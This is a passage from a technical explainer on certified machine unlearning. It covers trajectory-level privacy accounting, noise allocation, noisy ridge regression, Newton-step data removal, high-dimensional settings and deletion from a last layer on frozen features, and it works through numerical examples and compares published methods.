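If every weight is 1, u coincides with the actual run throughout, and each sensitivity Δₖ contributes a privacy loss of Δₖ/σₖ as soon as it arises. This is ordinary composition, the standard way of adding up privacy losses step by step. Smaller weights postpone part of the loss, and contraction shrinks the gap that remains to be closed.

Bok and colleagues assume a fixed limit on how far the two kinds of step can differ anywhere in the parameter space. Benarroch and colleagues observe that the proof uses this difference only at the points θₖ that the actual run visits, so they can give each record its own sequence of sensitivities instead of one limit for all records.

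### Dividing up the cost

The weights should make μ as small as possible. Adding the definitions of pₖ₊₁ and zₖ₊₁ gives

zₖ₊₁ + pₖ₊₁ = c·zₖ + Δₖ

Multiply this equation by c^(T+K−1−k) and sum over all T + K steps. Each z then appears once on each side with the same coefficient, apart from the first and the last, which are both zero. What remains is

Σₖ c^(T+K−1−k) pₖ₊₁ = Σₖ c^(T+K−1−k) Δₖ = N

N is the sum of the sensitivities, each discounted by the contraction of all later steps. Only the T training steps contribute, because the sensitivities are zero after training. The discounted shifts must add up to N whatever weights the proof uses.

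The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the smallest possible cost. For any two lists of numbers, the square of the sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Take the numbers c^(T+K−1−k)σₖ as one list and pₖ₊₁/σₖ as the other. Their products add up to N, so

N² ≤ V·μ², where V = Σₖ c^(2(T+K−1−k)) σₖ²

V is the sum of the noise variances, discounted in the same way as the pushes. No choice of weights can therefore bring μ below N/√V. The inequality becomes an equality when each shift pₖ₊₁ is proportional to c^(T+K−1−k)σₖ², and the certificate is then

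μ = N/√V

This has the same form as μ = r/σ, the rule for adding noise once. The discounted sum of sensitivities replaces the distance r, and the square root of the discounted variance replaces the standard deviation σ.

The proof can use this allocation only if u never has to close more of the gap than exists at the time. Let Nⱼ and Vⱼ be the parts of N and V that come from the first j steps. The condition is

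Vⱼ/V ≤ Nⱼ/N for j = 1, …, T

This condition requires that, at every point in training, the share of the noise variance used so far not exceed the share of the record's influence that has arisen so far. Suppose c = 1 and the run has two training steps and one unlearning step, all with noise σ. The record's sensitivities are 0 at the first step and 3 at the second. The formula would give μ = 3/(σ√3) ≈ 1.73/σ, but it would count noise from the first step, before the record had any influence. The proof cannot use that noise because the record's later effect may depend on how the noise moved the parameters. Using only the last two steps gives μ = 3/(σ√2) ≈ 2.12/σ.

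If the condition fails, the developer can still find the best permitted allocation by solving a convex quadratic program, and the certificate is valid but has a larger μ. The first version of Benarroch and colleagues' paper gave the formula for noisy training without this condition, and the current version adds it. They report that the condition held in all their full-batch experiments. It matters more when training goes through the data in batches, because a record may have no influence until its batch comes up.

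### Training without noise

The condition holds automatically when training is deterministic and only the unlearning steps add noise. Every Vⱼ up to j = T is then zero. The auxiliary process cannot close any of the gap during training, because without noise even a tiny shift would be detectable. It therefore follows the retraining trajectory until training ends, then closes the gap over the K noisy steps.

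N is now c^K times the bound on the gap at the end of training. If every unlearning step uses noise with the same standard deviation σ, solving for σ gives

σ = c^K·d_T / (μ·√(1 + c² + … + c^(2(K−1))))

where d_T stands for the bound. This is the running number that the developer already keeps for each record. One stored number per record is therefore enough, and the developer need not save gradients or old versions of the model. With noisy training the sensitivities are themselves random, and bounding them takes a further argument.

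For the three-point example with K = 2 and μ = 0.268, the formula gives the following noise levels:

| Contraction factor used | Bound on the gap after training | Bound after two more steps | Noise at each unlearning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true factor) | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.088 |
| 0.9 (guaranteed by λ) | 0.344 | 0.279 | 0.773 |
| 1 (convexity only) | 0.393 | 0.393 | 1.037 |

In the middle row, the first unlearning step shrinks the gap bound from 0.344 to 0.310, and the auxiliary process closes 0.139 of it. The second step shrinks the remaining 0.171 to 0.154, and the process closes all of it. Dividing these shifts of 0.139 and 0.154 by 0.773 gives 0.179 and 0.199, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.268. This total would have been 0.40 if the process had closed the whole gap at the first step, and 0.36 if it had closed the whole gap at the second.

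Noise of 0.77 would still make this model useless, since the new minimum is only 1.167. The example deletes a third of its data, whereas deleting one record among thousands normally moves the parameters far less. But the comparison between the rows does not depend on dataset size. The weaker contraction factor more than doubles the gap bound at the end of training and then hardly reduces it during unlearning, so the noise rises almost ninefold.

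The first version of Benarroch and colleagues' paper assumed strong convexity and a contraction factor c below 1, so it had no counterpart to the last row. The current version allows c = 1. For deterministic training, a smooth convex loss is therefore enough for a certificate, with σ = d_T/(μ√K), and strong convexity reduces the noise needed. This result also covers ridge regression without a penalty, even with more features than records.

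### What repeated noise gains over noise added once

With c = 1, taking more unlearning steps reduces the noise added at each step but not its discounted total. Each of four steps needs half as much noise as a single step would, but in a direction where the loss is flat, the noise from all four adds up to the same standard deviation. The advantage over adding noise once comes from directions where the loss is curved.

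Benarroch and colleagues' depth experiment used roughly c = 0.999 and K = 80. With these values, a developer who adds noise only once, after all 80 steps, needs 0.92 d_T/μ in every direction. Adding noise at every step requires only 0.11 d_T/μ each time. In the flattest direction, this noise accumulates to the same total as the single addition. In the steepest direction, a step of size 1/L cancels all earlier noise, so only the noise from the last step remains, about a ninth of what the single addition would leave. This reduction helps accuracy because the loss rises fastest in the steep directions.

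The three-point example shows a smaller gain of the same kind. Suppose the developer relies on the guaranteed factor of 0.9, but each step actually contracts by a factor of 0.4. Adding noise once, after both steps, would leave noise with a standard deviation of 1.04. If the developer instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.773 at each step, the second step shrinks the noise from the first to 0.309, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.83.

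These calculations use the exact conversion from ε and δ to μ. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses a simpler formula, μ = √(2 ln(1/δ) + 2ε) − √(2 ln(1/δ)). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 it gives 0.204 instead of 0.268, which is safe but requires about 31% more noise. The paper also requires the developer to withdraw the old model when publishing the new one, because an observer with both could compare them and might reconstruct the deleted data. After deterministic training the old model contains no noise, so the new model's certificate does not protect it. *Descent-to-Delete* also adds noise to the model published before the deletion, and a guarantee of (2ε, 2δ) still holds against an observer who sees both versions.

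### Composition and the last iterate

The same formula can certify training itself. If every training step adds noise σ and no record's sensitivity ever exceeds Δ, the formula for T steps without any unlearning becomes

μ = (Δ/σ) · √[(1 + c)(1 − c^T) / ((1 − c)(1 + c^T))]

Composition gives μ = (Δ/σ)·√T for the same run. It assumes the observer may see every model in the sequence, while the first formula assumes the observer sees only the last one. Bok and colleagues prove that the first formula is exact for strongly convex and smooth losses with step sizes up to 2/(L + m), so no analysis can improve it without further assumptions.

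With c below 1, the last-iterate bound levels off as T grows. Benarroch and colleagues apply it to their example with 38,400 records and 1,537 parameters, where c is about 0.91. The inputs and targets have length at most 1, so with overwhelming probability no record's gradient is longer than 2.66 during training. At a step size of 1/42,240, the sensitivity Δ is then at most 0.000063. The noise σ at each step is 0.00069, so Δ/σ is about 0.09.

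| Training steps | Factor multiplying Δ/σ, last iterate | Factor multiplying Δ/σ, composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.05 | 3.16 |
| 50 | 4.54 | 7.07 |
| 800 | 4.58 | 28.3 |

For the same 800-step training run with the same noise, μ is about 0.42 by the last-iterate formula and about 2.6 by composition. At δ = 0.00001, these values correspond to an ε of 1.64 and about 14, respectively. Anyone asking for deletion would have the ε = 1.64 guarantee without any unlearning steps.

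The gain depends on running many more steps than 1/(1 − c). In the real depth experiment, whose inputs are not normalised to length 1, c is about 0.999, and 800 steps are too few for the bound to level off. The last-iterate value is only about 2.4% below the composition value, so strong convexity holds but barely tightens the bound.

Bok and colleagues also compared the methods on logistic regression with a ridge penalty, trained in batches to recognise handwritten digits. They kept the algorithm and its noise fixed and recalculated ε at δ = 0.00001:

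| Accounting method | ε after 50 passes through the data | ε after 100 passes | ε after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 30.51 | 49.88 | 83.83 |
| Earlier last-iterate bounds | 5.82 | 7.61 | 9.88 |
| Shifted interpolation | 4.34 | 5.60 | 7.58 |

Training for 200 passes instead of 50 raised test accuracy from 90.12% to 91.37%. Better accounting allows some of that longer training, though an ε of 7.58 is still a weak guarantee.

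If the loss is only convex, c = 1 and the last-iterate factor becomes √T, the same as for composition. The bound then grows without limit as T increases, unless the parameters are kept in a bounded region. Suppose the algorithm projects them into a convex region of diameter D after every step. Two runs are never more than D apart, so the auxiliary process can start just t steps before the end, with an initial gap of D. This gives N = D + tΔ and V = tσ². Taking t close to D/Δ makes μ about 2√(DΔ)/σ, regardless of how long training has lasted. Bok and colleagues prove a bound of this form and show that it is tight up to a constant factor.

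### The earlier bound for Langevin unlearning

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, had already certified noisy training followed by noisy steps on updated data. They use the Rényi divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q through the average of (P/Q)^α under Q:

D_α(P‖Q) = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^α]) / (α − 1)

For two Gaussians with the same variance and means μ standard deviations apart, the Rényi divergence of order α is αμ²/2. The analysis assumes that no record's gradient has norm greater than M, that the parameters are projected into a ball, and that training runs until the distribution of the model's parameters stops changing. Deletion here means replacing one record with another. Training and unlearning use the same noise level, so the developer has to choose it before knowing which record to delete.

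For strongly convex losses, the divergence before unlearning is at most 4αM²/(mσ²n²), where the loss is an average over n records and the noise variance at each step is 2ησ². The exact Gaussian formula gives at most half of this for the same case. Each unlearning step then multiplies the older bound by about exp(−2ηm/α) at best. Under the Gaussian accounting with equal noise in both phases, each step multiplies μ by c = 1 − ηm and the corresponding divergence by about exp(−2ηm). The older bound therefore needs at least α times as many steps for the same reduction.

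The order α has to be fairly large for a useful guarantee. Converting the divergence to ε adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), and at δ = 0.00001 this term alone exceeds 1 unless α is above 12.5. The effect of the slower decay depends on the contraction. When Benarroch and colleagues gave both methods the same uniform limit on gradients in their depth experiment, the new accounting led to lower error at ε = 0.1, but the results were the same from about ε = 0.5. With c near 0.999, 80 unlearning steps reduce the gap by only about 8%, so a faster rate of decay makes little difference.

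The two approaches differ more for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. For these, Chien and colleagues rely on the log-Sobolev constant C, which measures how slowly noisy gradient descent converges to its final distribution. Each unlearning step divides the divergence bound by (1 + 2ησ²/C)^(1/α). They prove an upper limit for C, but it grows exponentially with the ratio of the ball's squared radius to the noise variance. If the radius plus ηM is 1 and the noise variance per step is 0.1, the limit is about 6 × 10¹⁸. With this value of C, the divergence bound falls by less than one part in 10¹⁹ per step.

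Chien and colleagues note that the exponential dependence may be loose, and they restrict their experiments to strongly convex logistic regression. In those experiments, a single noisy unlearning step gave better accuracy than *Descent-to-Delete* at the same ε. The certificate for deterministic training does not use the log-Sobolev constant. With c = 1, it needs only the sum of the record's sensitivities, and using 80 unlearning steps instead of one cuts the noise per step to about a ninth.

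## What the quadratic loss of ridge regression adds

When training is deterministic, the data and starting point determine a single run, and the developer can measure the deleted record's gradients along it. Noisy training can produce many different runs, and the guarantee compares the distributions over all of them. The proof therefore needs fixed numbers s₀, s₁, … that bound the sensitivity at each step in every possible run.

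The squared loss has no valid sensitivities to put into the certificate. The deleted record's gradient has length ‖xᵢ‖ · |xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ|, which grows without limit as θ moves away from a good fit, and Gaussian noise can move θ any distance, though large moves are unlikely. Strong convexity makes noisy ridge regression contract at every step, but this only limits how far two runs on the same data drift apart and does not bound the deleted record's gradient.

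One remedy is to use a loss with bounded gradients, such as logistic regression's, where the norm of a record's gradient never exceeds the norm of its input. Another is gradient clipping, which limits the gradient's norm for any loss. Both give a fixed bound for noisy training, but Benarroch and colleagues object that clipping caps every record at the same level and so obscures the differences between records that per-instance unlearning relies on. They instead use the fact that the gradient in ridge regression, unlike in logistic regression, is a linear function of the parameters.

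### Noisy ridge iterates are Gaussian

With noise, a training step of ridge regression is

θₖ₊₁ = Mθₖ + ηXᵀy + Zₖ₊₁

where M = I − η(XᵀX + λI) as before and Zₖ₊₁ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The step multiplies the parameters by a fixed matrix, adds a fixed vector and adds Gaussian noise. Each of these operations turns a Gaussian vector into another Gaussian vector. If training starts from a fixed θ₀, then every later θₖ is Gaussian, with mean and covariance

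mₖ = Mᵏθ₀ + η(I + M + … + Mᵏ⁻¹)Xᵀy

Σₖ = σ²(I + M² + … + M²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)

The mean is what the same algorithm would have produced without noise. The covariance adds up the noise from each earlier step, after later steps have shrunk it.

The prediction error on the deleted record, rₖ = xᵢᵀθₖ − yᵢ, is a weighted sum of the parameters minus a constant, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is uₖ = xᵢᵀmₖ − yᵢ and its variance is vₖ = xᵢᵀΣₖxᵢ. The developer can calculate both from the data without rerunning the training.

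The sensitivity depends on the size of this error, whichever its sign. The square of a standard normal variable follows a chi-squared distribution. If the variable has a mean other than zero, the distribution of its square is called non-central chi-squared. Here rₖ²/vₖ follows that distribution with one degree of freedom and non-centrality uₖ²/vₖ. If the target has several components, the squared errors add up and there is one degree of freedom per component. Let qₖ be a value that this variable exceeds with only a small chosen probability. Then

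sₖ = η ‖xᵢ‖ √(vₖ qₖ)

bounds the sensitivity at step k except with that probability.

Because of contraction, the variance vₖ never exceeds σ²h/η for step sizes up to 1/L. Here h = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ is the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted model's prediction for the record depends on the record's own target. In the depth experiment, σ²/η is 0.02, and the leverages of the 38,400 records add up to at most 1,537, the number of parameters. For a record of average leverage, the noise in the prediction therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.03 metres, compared with the model's typical training error of about 0.8 metres.

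The calculation does not work for logistic regression because the gradient there is a nonlinear function of the parameters. The distribution therefore stops being Gaussian after the second step and has no convenient formula. Benarroch and colleagues state that they have no per-record bounds for noisy training beyond ridge regression.

### One bound for every step

The sensitivity bounds must hold at all T training steps. Benarroch and colleagues split the total allowance δ into δ_s, for runs that break a sensitivity bound, and δ_m, for the privacy accounting. They give each step a failure probability of δ_s/T. The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, so all T bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ_s. This union bound does not require the steps to be independent, which matters because the errors at neighbouring steps are almost the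 same.

In the depth experiment, where δ_s is 0.000013, extending the bound from one step to all 800 increases the noise allowance only from about 4.2 to about 5.5 standard deviations. Dividing δ differently between its two parts changes the result by only a few per cent.

In the three-point example, suppose training adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 at each step and δ = 0.00001 is split evenly. Each of the three steps then gets a failure probability of about 0.0000017, which corresponds to 4.65 standard deviations.

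| Steps taken | Mean error on the deleted point | Standard deviation of the error | Sensitivity without noise | Bound with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.157 |
| 2 | −0.83 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.132 |

With the guaranteed contraction factor of 0.9, the discounted sum of the sensitivities at the end of training rises from 0.344 to 0.434, and the smaller allowance δ_m lowers the permitted μ from 0.268 to 0.257. The noise needed for two unlearning steps therefore rises from 0.77 to 1.01. Including the training noise in the certificate does not offset this increase, because that noise contributes less than 1% of the discounted variance, while the margins for it raise the sensitivities by about a quarter.

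More training noise would supply more of the variance but also widen the margins. The best level depends on which record someone will ask to delete, which the developer cannot know during training. Benarroch and colleagues therefore keep the training noise small enough that the model stays accurate and do not tune it further.

The method also covers forget sets of several records and training in batches. For a forget set, the developer needs the length of the summed gradient. This gradient is still a linear function of the Gaussian parameters, so its squared length follows a weighted sum of non-central chi-squared variables. With batches in a fixed order, the matrix M changes from step to step, but the parameters stay Gaussian. A record's sensitivity is zero except at steps that use its batch, so the union bound has to cover only those steps.

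### A virtual run completes the proof

The accounting requires independent Gaussian noise at every step, so we cannot complete the argument by considering only the runs in which every sensitivity bound holds. Selecting those runs changes the distribution of the noise. In the three-point example, the bound after one step rules out extreme values of Z₁, so Z₁ is no longer Gaussian. The bound after two steps rules out extreme values of 0.3Z₁ + Z₂, so a high Z₁ makes a high Z₂ less likely and the two are no longer independent.

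Benarroch and colleagues instead define a virtual mechanism that exists only in the proof. It trains like the real algorithm, with the same noise, but scales down the deleted record's contribution whenever its sensitivity would exceed sₖ. The noise keeps its distribution, and the sensitivity bounds hold in every run.

Only the retain-set step φ_R has to contract. Clipping one record makes the training step non-linear but leaves φ_R unchanged. The steps on the full dataset may be arbitrary as long as they stay within sₖ of φ_R. The proof therefore applies to the virtual mechanism and gives it an (ε, δ_m) certificate.

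The real and virtual runs coincide unless a sensitivity bound fails, which happens with probability at most δ_s. For any set S of models, the probabilities that the two end in S therefore differ by at most δ_s. On the other side of the comparison, the algorithm trains without the deleted record, so there is nothing to clip and the two mechanisms are identical. Together this gives

Pr[real ∈ S] ≤ Pr[virtual ∈ S] + δ_s ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference ∈ S] + δ_m + δ_s

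The last two terms add up to δ, which completes the certificate as Benarroch and colleagues define it. Their definition contains only this direction of the inequality. With the two sides exchanged, the same argument gives

Pr[reference ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[virtual ∈ S] + δ_m ≤ e^ε · Pr[real ∈ S] + δ_m + e^ε δ_s

When ε = 1 and δ is split evenly, the allowance in this direction is about 1.86δ. A developer who wants the guarantee in both directions can choose a smaller δ_s, which widens the margins only slightly.

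A similar argument shows that noisy ridge training is itself differentially private. The earlier example with 38,400 records relied on this for its limit of 2.66 on gradient length. The limit can depend only on the assumption that inputs and targets have length at most 1, not on the actual data. If training starts from zero, the mean of the parameters always has length at most √n/(2√λ), which is 1.58 in the example. The noise adds less than 0.08, except with probability 10⁻⁸. Predictions are then at most 1.66 in size, and errors and gradients are at most 2.66. This argument needs the ridge penalty because the bound on the mean grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

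### What one request costs

The developer needs the means uₖ and variances vₖ for every training step. Calculating them by repeatedly multiplying by M would be slow, but M has the same eigenvectors as XᵀX. Once the developer has found these eigenvectors, raising M to a power only requires raising its eigenvalues to that power. Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, where p is the number of parameters, and only has to be done once for all later requests.

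For a single target, one request then takes on the order of Tp operations to compute the sensitivity bounds and Knp for the K unlearning steps. With the dimensions of the depth experiment, the bounds take about 1.2 million operations and the 80 unlearning steps about 4.7 billion. Retraining for 800 steps would take ten times as many operations as unlearning, and in general the saving is a factor of T/K.

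Noisy training also needs less bookkeeping than deterministic training. The developer does not have to keep a running number for each record, because the bounds follow from the data and the training settings. A forget set can be any group of records, including one nobody anticipated during training.

### Deleting a record by formula

The quadratic loss also allows a different method, which updates the minimum directly. Write A = XᵀX + λI. The minimum of the full loss is θ* = A⁻¹Xᵀy. Deleting record i changes A to A − xᵢxᵢᵀ and Xᵀy to Xᵀy − xᵢyᵢ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after such a change without inverting it again:

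(A − xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹xᵢxᵢᵀA⁻¹ / (1 − h)

where h is again the leverage xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ. Multiplying by the new right-hand side and simplifying gives the minimum on the retain set, known as the leave-one-out solution:

θ*_R = θ* + A⁻¹xᵢ (xᵢᵀθ* − yᵢ) / (1 − h)

In the three-point example, A = 7, θ* = 9/7, h = 1/7, and the error on the deleted point is −5/7. The formula gives 9/7 − 5/42 = 7/6, which matches the new minimum found earlier.

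The result is exactly the model we would get by solving the problem on the retain set, so it needs no noise, and both ε and δ are zero. It also takes little compute. With the eigenvectors already stored, computing A⁻¹xᵢ takes about 2p² operations, or under five million in the depth experiment.

The formula gives the wrong result when applied to an unfinished run. After three steps the example model is at 1.251, and the same correction moves it to 1.126. The new minimum is 1.167, and three steps on the retain set would have reached 1.092, so the corrected model matches neither. The remaining difference depends on the deleted point.

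### Newton steps for other convex losses

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, extended the formula to other linear models with a ridge penalty, such as logistic regression. They start from the trained model θ* and apply

θ⁻ = θ* + H⁻¹g

where H is the Hessian of the retain loss at θ* and g is the deleted record's gradient there, including its share of the penalty. This is a Newton step. It approximates the retain loss by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature at θ* and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. For ridge regression the approximation is exact and the step reduces to the leave-one-out formula.

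For other losses the curvature changes along the way, so the step misses the minimum slightly. Guo and colleagues measure the miss by the gradient of the retain loss at θ⁻, called the gradient residual, which is zero only at the true minimum. Suppose the penalty is (λn/2)‖θ‖² for n records, no record's gradient is longer than C, inputs have length at most 1, and the second derivative of the loss changes by at most γ times the change in the prediction. The residual is then at most

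4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

For logistic regression, γ = 1/4 and C = 1, so with λ = 0.01 and 10,001 records the bound on the residual is 1. The residual shrinks as 1/n and the total curvature grows with n, so the parameter error shrinks roughly as 1/n². Guo and colleagues also give a bound that the developer computes from the data, and this bound is much smaller in practice.

A small residual is not enough for a certificate. Guo and colleagues give the example of a dataset where each record has a feature that is zero in every other record. With a penalty, that feature's weight is exactly zero if the model was trained without the record. A procedure that reduces the weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight knows the record was in the data.

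To hide the residual, they add a random linear term bᵀθ to the training loss. Training then ends at a point where the gradient of the original loss is −b instead of zero. A model with residual u is the exact minimum for a slightly different random vector, b − u. If b is Gaussian and varies much more than the length of u, an observer cannot tell which vector the developer drew. For a residual of length at most r and noise with standard deviation σ, their certificate is

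ε = (r/σ) √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

Adding this noise during training has a drawback that Sekhari and colleagues wanted to avoid. They also use a Newton step, but they add the noise afterwards and only to the model they release.

### What happens before convergence

Benarroch and colleagues tested this certificate on the depth data after different numbers of training steps. On a quadratic loss, the Newton correction removes the deleted record's gradient exactly and leaves the rest unchanged. The residual therefore equals the gradient of the full training loss at the point where training stopped, so it measures how far training was from convergence. The table lists their measured residuals with σ = 0.5, and the values of ε that the formula gives at δ = 1/38,400.

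| Training steps | Gradient residual | ε of the Newton certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35,901 | 336,000 |
| 500 | 1,496 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 451.6 | 4,200 |
| 2,000 | 75.1 | 700 |
| 5,000 | 1.07 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 4.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.47 | 4.4 |

An ε of 4,200 gives no meaningful guarantee. With the same noise level of 0.5 and a single unlearning step, trajectory-level accounting gives an ε between roughly 1 and 10 at every training length. Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the exact minimum on the retain set, so all the remaining training error raises ε. Trajectory-level accounting compares two runs of the same length, so how far both runs still are from convergence does not affect ε.

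The comparison favors the Newton step in one respect. The theorem requires a bound on the residual that does not depend on b, but Benarroch and colleagues used the measured residual because the provable bound was too loose. The residual also stopped falling at 0.47, probably because of single-precision rounding, so even a fully trained ridge model did not reach the theoretical ε of zero.

This correction does poorly before convergence because it uses only the deleted record's gradient and assumes that the full gradient is zero. A full Newton step uses the whole gradient of the retain loss, and on a quadratic loss it reaches the new minimum from any starting point. In the three-point example, the retain gradient at 1.251 is 0.506. Dividing it by the curvature of 6 and subtracting the result from 1.251 gives 1.167, the exact minimum. This minimum depends only on the retain set, so it contains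 no information about the deleted record. For a ridge model with 1,537 parameters, a developer who has stored XᵀX and Xᵀy can therefore delete records this way without adding noise, up to rounding error.

Trajectory-level accounting is more useful where the exact solution is unavailable or unwanted. A developer may prefer to keep a model that stopped training early, or one trained in batches, which does not converge to the same minimum. Benarroch and colleagues also point out that A has no inverse when there is no penalty and more features than records, a case the trajectory certificate covers. A large A is also hard to invert. With 100,000 parameters, it has ten billion entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁵ operations. Finally, there is no exact formula for the solution when the loss is not quadratic, as in logistic regression.

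### As many parameters as records

Many proofs about unlearning assume far more records than parameters. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reviews settings where the number of features is proportional to the number of records or exceeds it, and lists machine unlearning among the problems where this happens. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common assumption about strong convexity fails in such settings, even for ridge regression.

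The assumption requires each individual record's loss to be strongly convex with a constant that does not shrink as the dataset grows, and smooth with a constant that does not grow. If each record carries a share λ/n of the penalty, the Hessian of its loss is xᵢxᵢᵀ + (λ/n)I. The curvature is λ/n + ‖xᵢ‖² in the direction of the input and λ/n in every direction orthogonal to it. Smoothness therefore limits the length of the inputs, and strong convexity requires λ to grow in proportion to n.

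With 10,000 records, 10,000 parameters and inputs of length 1, these requirements conflict. The eigenvalues of XᵀX add up to 10,000, so the data contribute an average curvature of 1 per direction. A reasonable penalty has a similar size, such as λ = 1, which gives each record's loss a strong convexity constant of 0.0001. Raising that constant to 1 would require λ = 10,000, a penalty that would outweigh the data and push almost all weights to zero.

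The contraction factor does not depend on this assumption, because it uses the curvature of the total loss. If the inputs in this example are random Gaussian vectors, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is about 4, so the total loss has m of at least 1 and L of about 5. A step size of 1/L then gives a contraction factor c of about 0.8. Trajectory-level accounting therefore still applies, but one record's gradient can be about as large as the average curvature, so the gap that deletion has to close does not shrink as the dataset grows. At that rate of contraction, reducing the gap a hundredfold takes about 21 steps on the retain set.

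Accuracy guarantees for Newton steps are affected more. Pandey and colleagues insert realistic constants into the bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for the loss on new data, and find that it grows with n instead of shrinking. This makes the old proof uninformative in this setting, but the method may still work. Pandey and colleagues' own analysis requires a convex loss for each record and a strongly convex penalty, and allows the constant for a single record to shrink as 1/n. But it assumes random inputs with suitably light tails, and the certificate may fail for a very small fraction of datasets.

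Under these assumptions, one full Newton step from the exact minimum, followed by Gaussian noise, is provably enough to delete k records with guarantee μ. The noise needs a standard deviation of R/μ, where R scales as √(k³/n) apart from logarithmic factors. As the number of records n grows, the difference in loss between the unlearned and retrained models on a new record goes to zero if k grows more slowly than n^¼. For a million records, n^¼ is about 32.

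*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, concluded instead that even a single deletion needs at least two Newton steps for good accuracy. It used a stricter definition with no δ, which requires noise with heavier tails than the Gaussian. In p dimensions, the length of this noise vector is about pR/ε, compared with √p·R/μ for Gaussian noise. The effect on a typical prediction is smaller than the length by a factor of √p, so it is about √p·R/ε for the heavier-tailed noise and R/μ for Gaussian noise. After one Newton step R is about 1/√n, so when p grows in proportion to n, the effect of the heavier-tailed noise stays constant while that of Gaussian noise vanishes. A second Newton step makes R small enough for either kind of noise.

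Simulations by Pandey and colleagues agree with this. They trained logistic regression with a ridge penalty on between 500 and 5,000 records, with as many parameters (p) as records, and deleted 1, 5 or 10 records. The difference in loss from the retrained model fell roughly as 1/√p with Gaussian noise, but did not fall with the heavier-tailed noise. The difference also grew roughly as k^1.4, where k is the number of deleted records, which is slower than the k² in the theorem.

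For ridge regression, the Newton step is exact at any ratio of parameters to records, so R is zero. For logistic regression, the theorem gives the right rate but no usable noise level. With 10,000 records, 10,000 parameters and λ = 0.5, the constants that Pandey and colleagues list give noise hundreds of times larger than the coefficients. They suggest estimating R instead, for instance by retraining without 100 randomly chosen sets of records and scaling up the largest error. They have not fully proved that noise set this way satisfies the certificate.

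## Certified deletion from a last layer on frozen features

Developers seldom fit ridge regression to raw images or text. More often they train a linear model on top of a network that someone has already trained. They keep that network's weights fixed, or frozen, and use it as a feature extractor, which turns each input x into a vector of features ψ(x). Training then adjusts only the linear model, called the last layer or head. With the squared loss and a ridge penalty, the head minimises

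f(θ) = Σⱼ ½ (ψ(xⱼ)ᵀθ − yⱼ)² + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

The extractor is highly non-linear in x, but it does not depend on θ. As a function of θ, the loss is the ridge regression loss with ψ(xⱼ) in place of xⱼ, so the same contraction factor and certificates apply. The losses for logistic regression and its multiclass version, softmax regression, are convex in θ for the same reason. The loss for a head with its own hidden layer is generally not convex.

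### When the certificate covers the whole model

The certificate compares two heads trained on the same features. If the extractor never saw the forget set, retraining everything without that data would produce the same extractor, so a certificate for the head covers the whole model. Guo and colleagues make this argument for extractors trained on public data.

If the extractor was trained on the forget set, the certificate covers only the head. Even the reference run in the proof uses features that the deleted records helped shape, and nothing bounds what the extractor retains about those records.

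Checking the model's predictions does not reveal this problem. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) took networks from several uncertified unlearning methods, froze their features and trained a new head on the retain set. Every network then scored close to zero on the forgotten data, as a retrained network would, including one whose original head still classified that data almost as accurately as before unlearning. The features still differed from those of a retrained network, but this showed only when the new head was trained on some of the forgotten data. In *FG-OrIU* (2026), the simplest method tested sets the head's weights for the forgotten classes to zero. A new head trained on all the data easily recovered those classes, because the features had not changed.

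However, such a recovery does not prove that the extractor was trained on the data. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trained a network without the forgotten class, and a linear classifier trained on its frozen features could still recognise that class with substantial accuracy. Features learned from other classes are often good enough to identify a new one. To know whether a head's certificate covers the whole model, the developer therefore needs to know what the extractor was trained on.

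In an intermediate case, the extractor is trained on the private data with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues prove that an extractor with guarantee (ε₁, δ₁) and a head with guarantee (ε₂, δ₂) together have guarantee (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). They tested this on photographs of house numbers, allowing for ten deletions. At a total ε of about 0.1, a fully private network classified 22.7% of the digits correctly, while a private extractor with a certified head reached 71.2%, because the head needs much less noise and can partly correct for the noisy features.

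The extractor in the main experiment by Benarroch and colleagues almost meets the conditions for an independent extractor. It comes from *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), which trained vision networks without labels on 142 million images. To choose those images, Oquab and colleagues sorted a huge collection of web images into 100,000 clusters and drew on clusters that resembled existing datasets. One of these datasets was the training split of NYU Depth V2, the dataset from which the experiment later deletes records. The selection added a million web images of similar scenes but excluded the split's own photographs and near-duplicates of them. A cluster qualified if it matched more than three photographs, so a single photograph could in principle decide whether thousands of web images entered the training data. The effect of any one photograph on the extractor is probably tiny,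 but the certificate does not bound it.

A second gap arises after feature extraction. Benarroch and colleagues rescale each feature using its mean and standard deviation over all training records, including the one to be deleted. They also choose λ by comparing models trained on all the records. The certificate treats the rescaling and λ as fixed. A strict guarantee for the whole pipeline would require setting them from other data or accounting for their dependence on the deleted record.

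### Predicting depth from photographs

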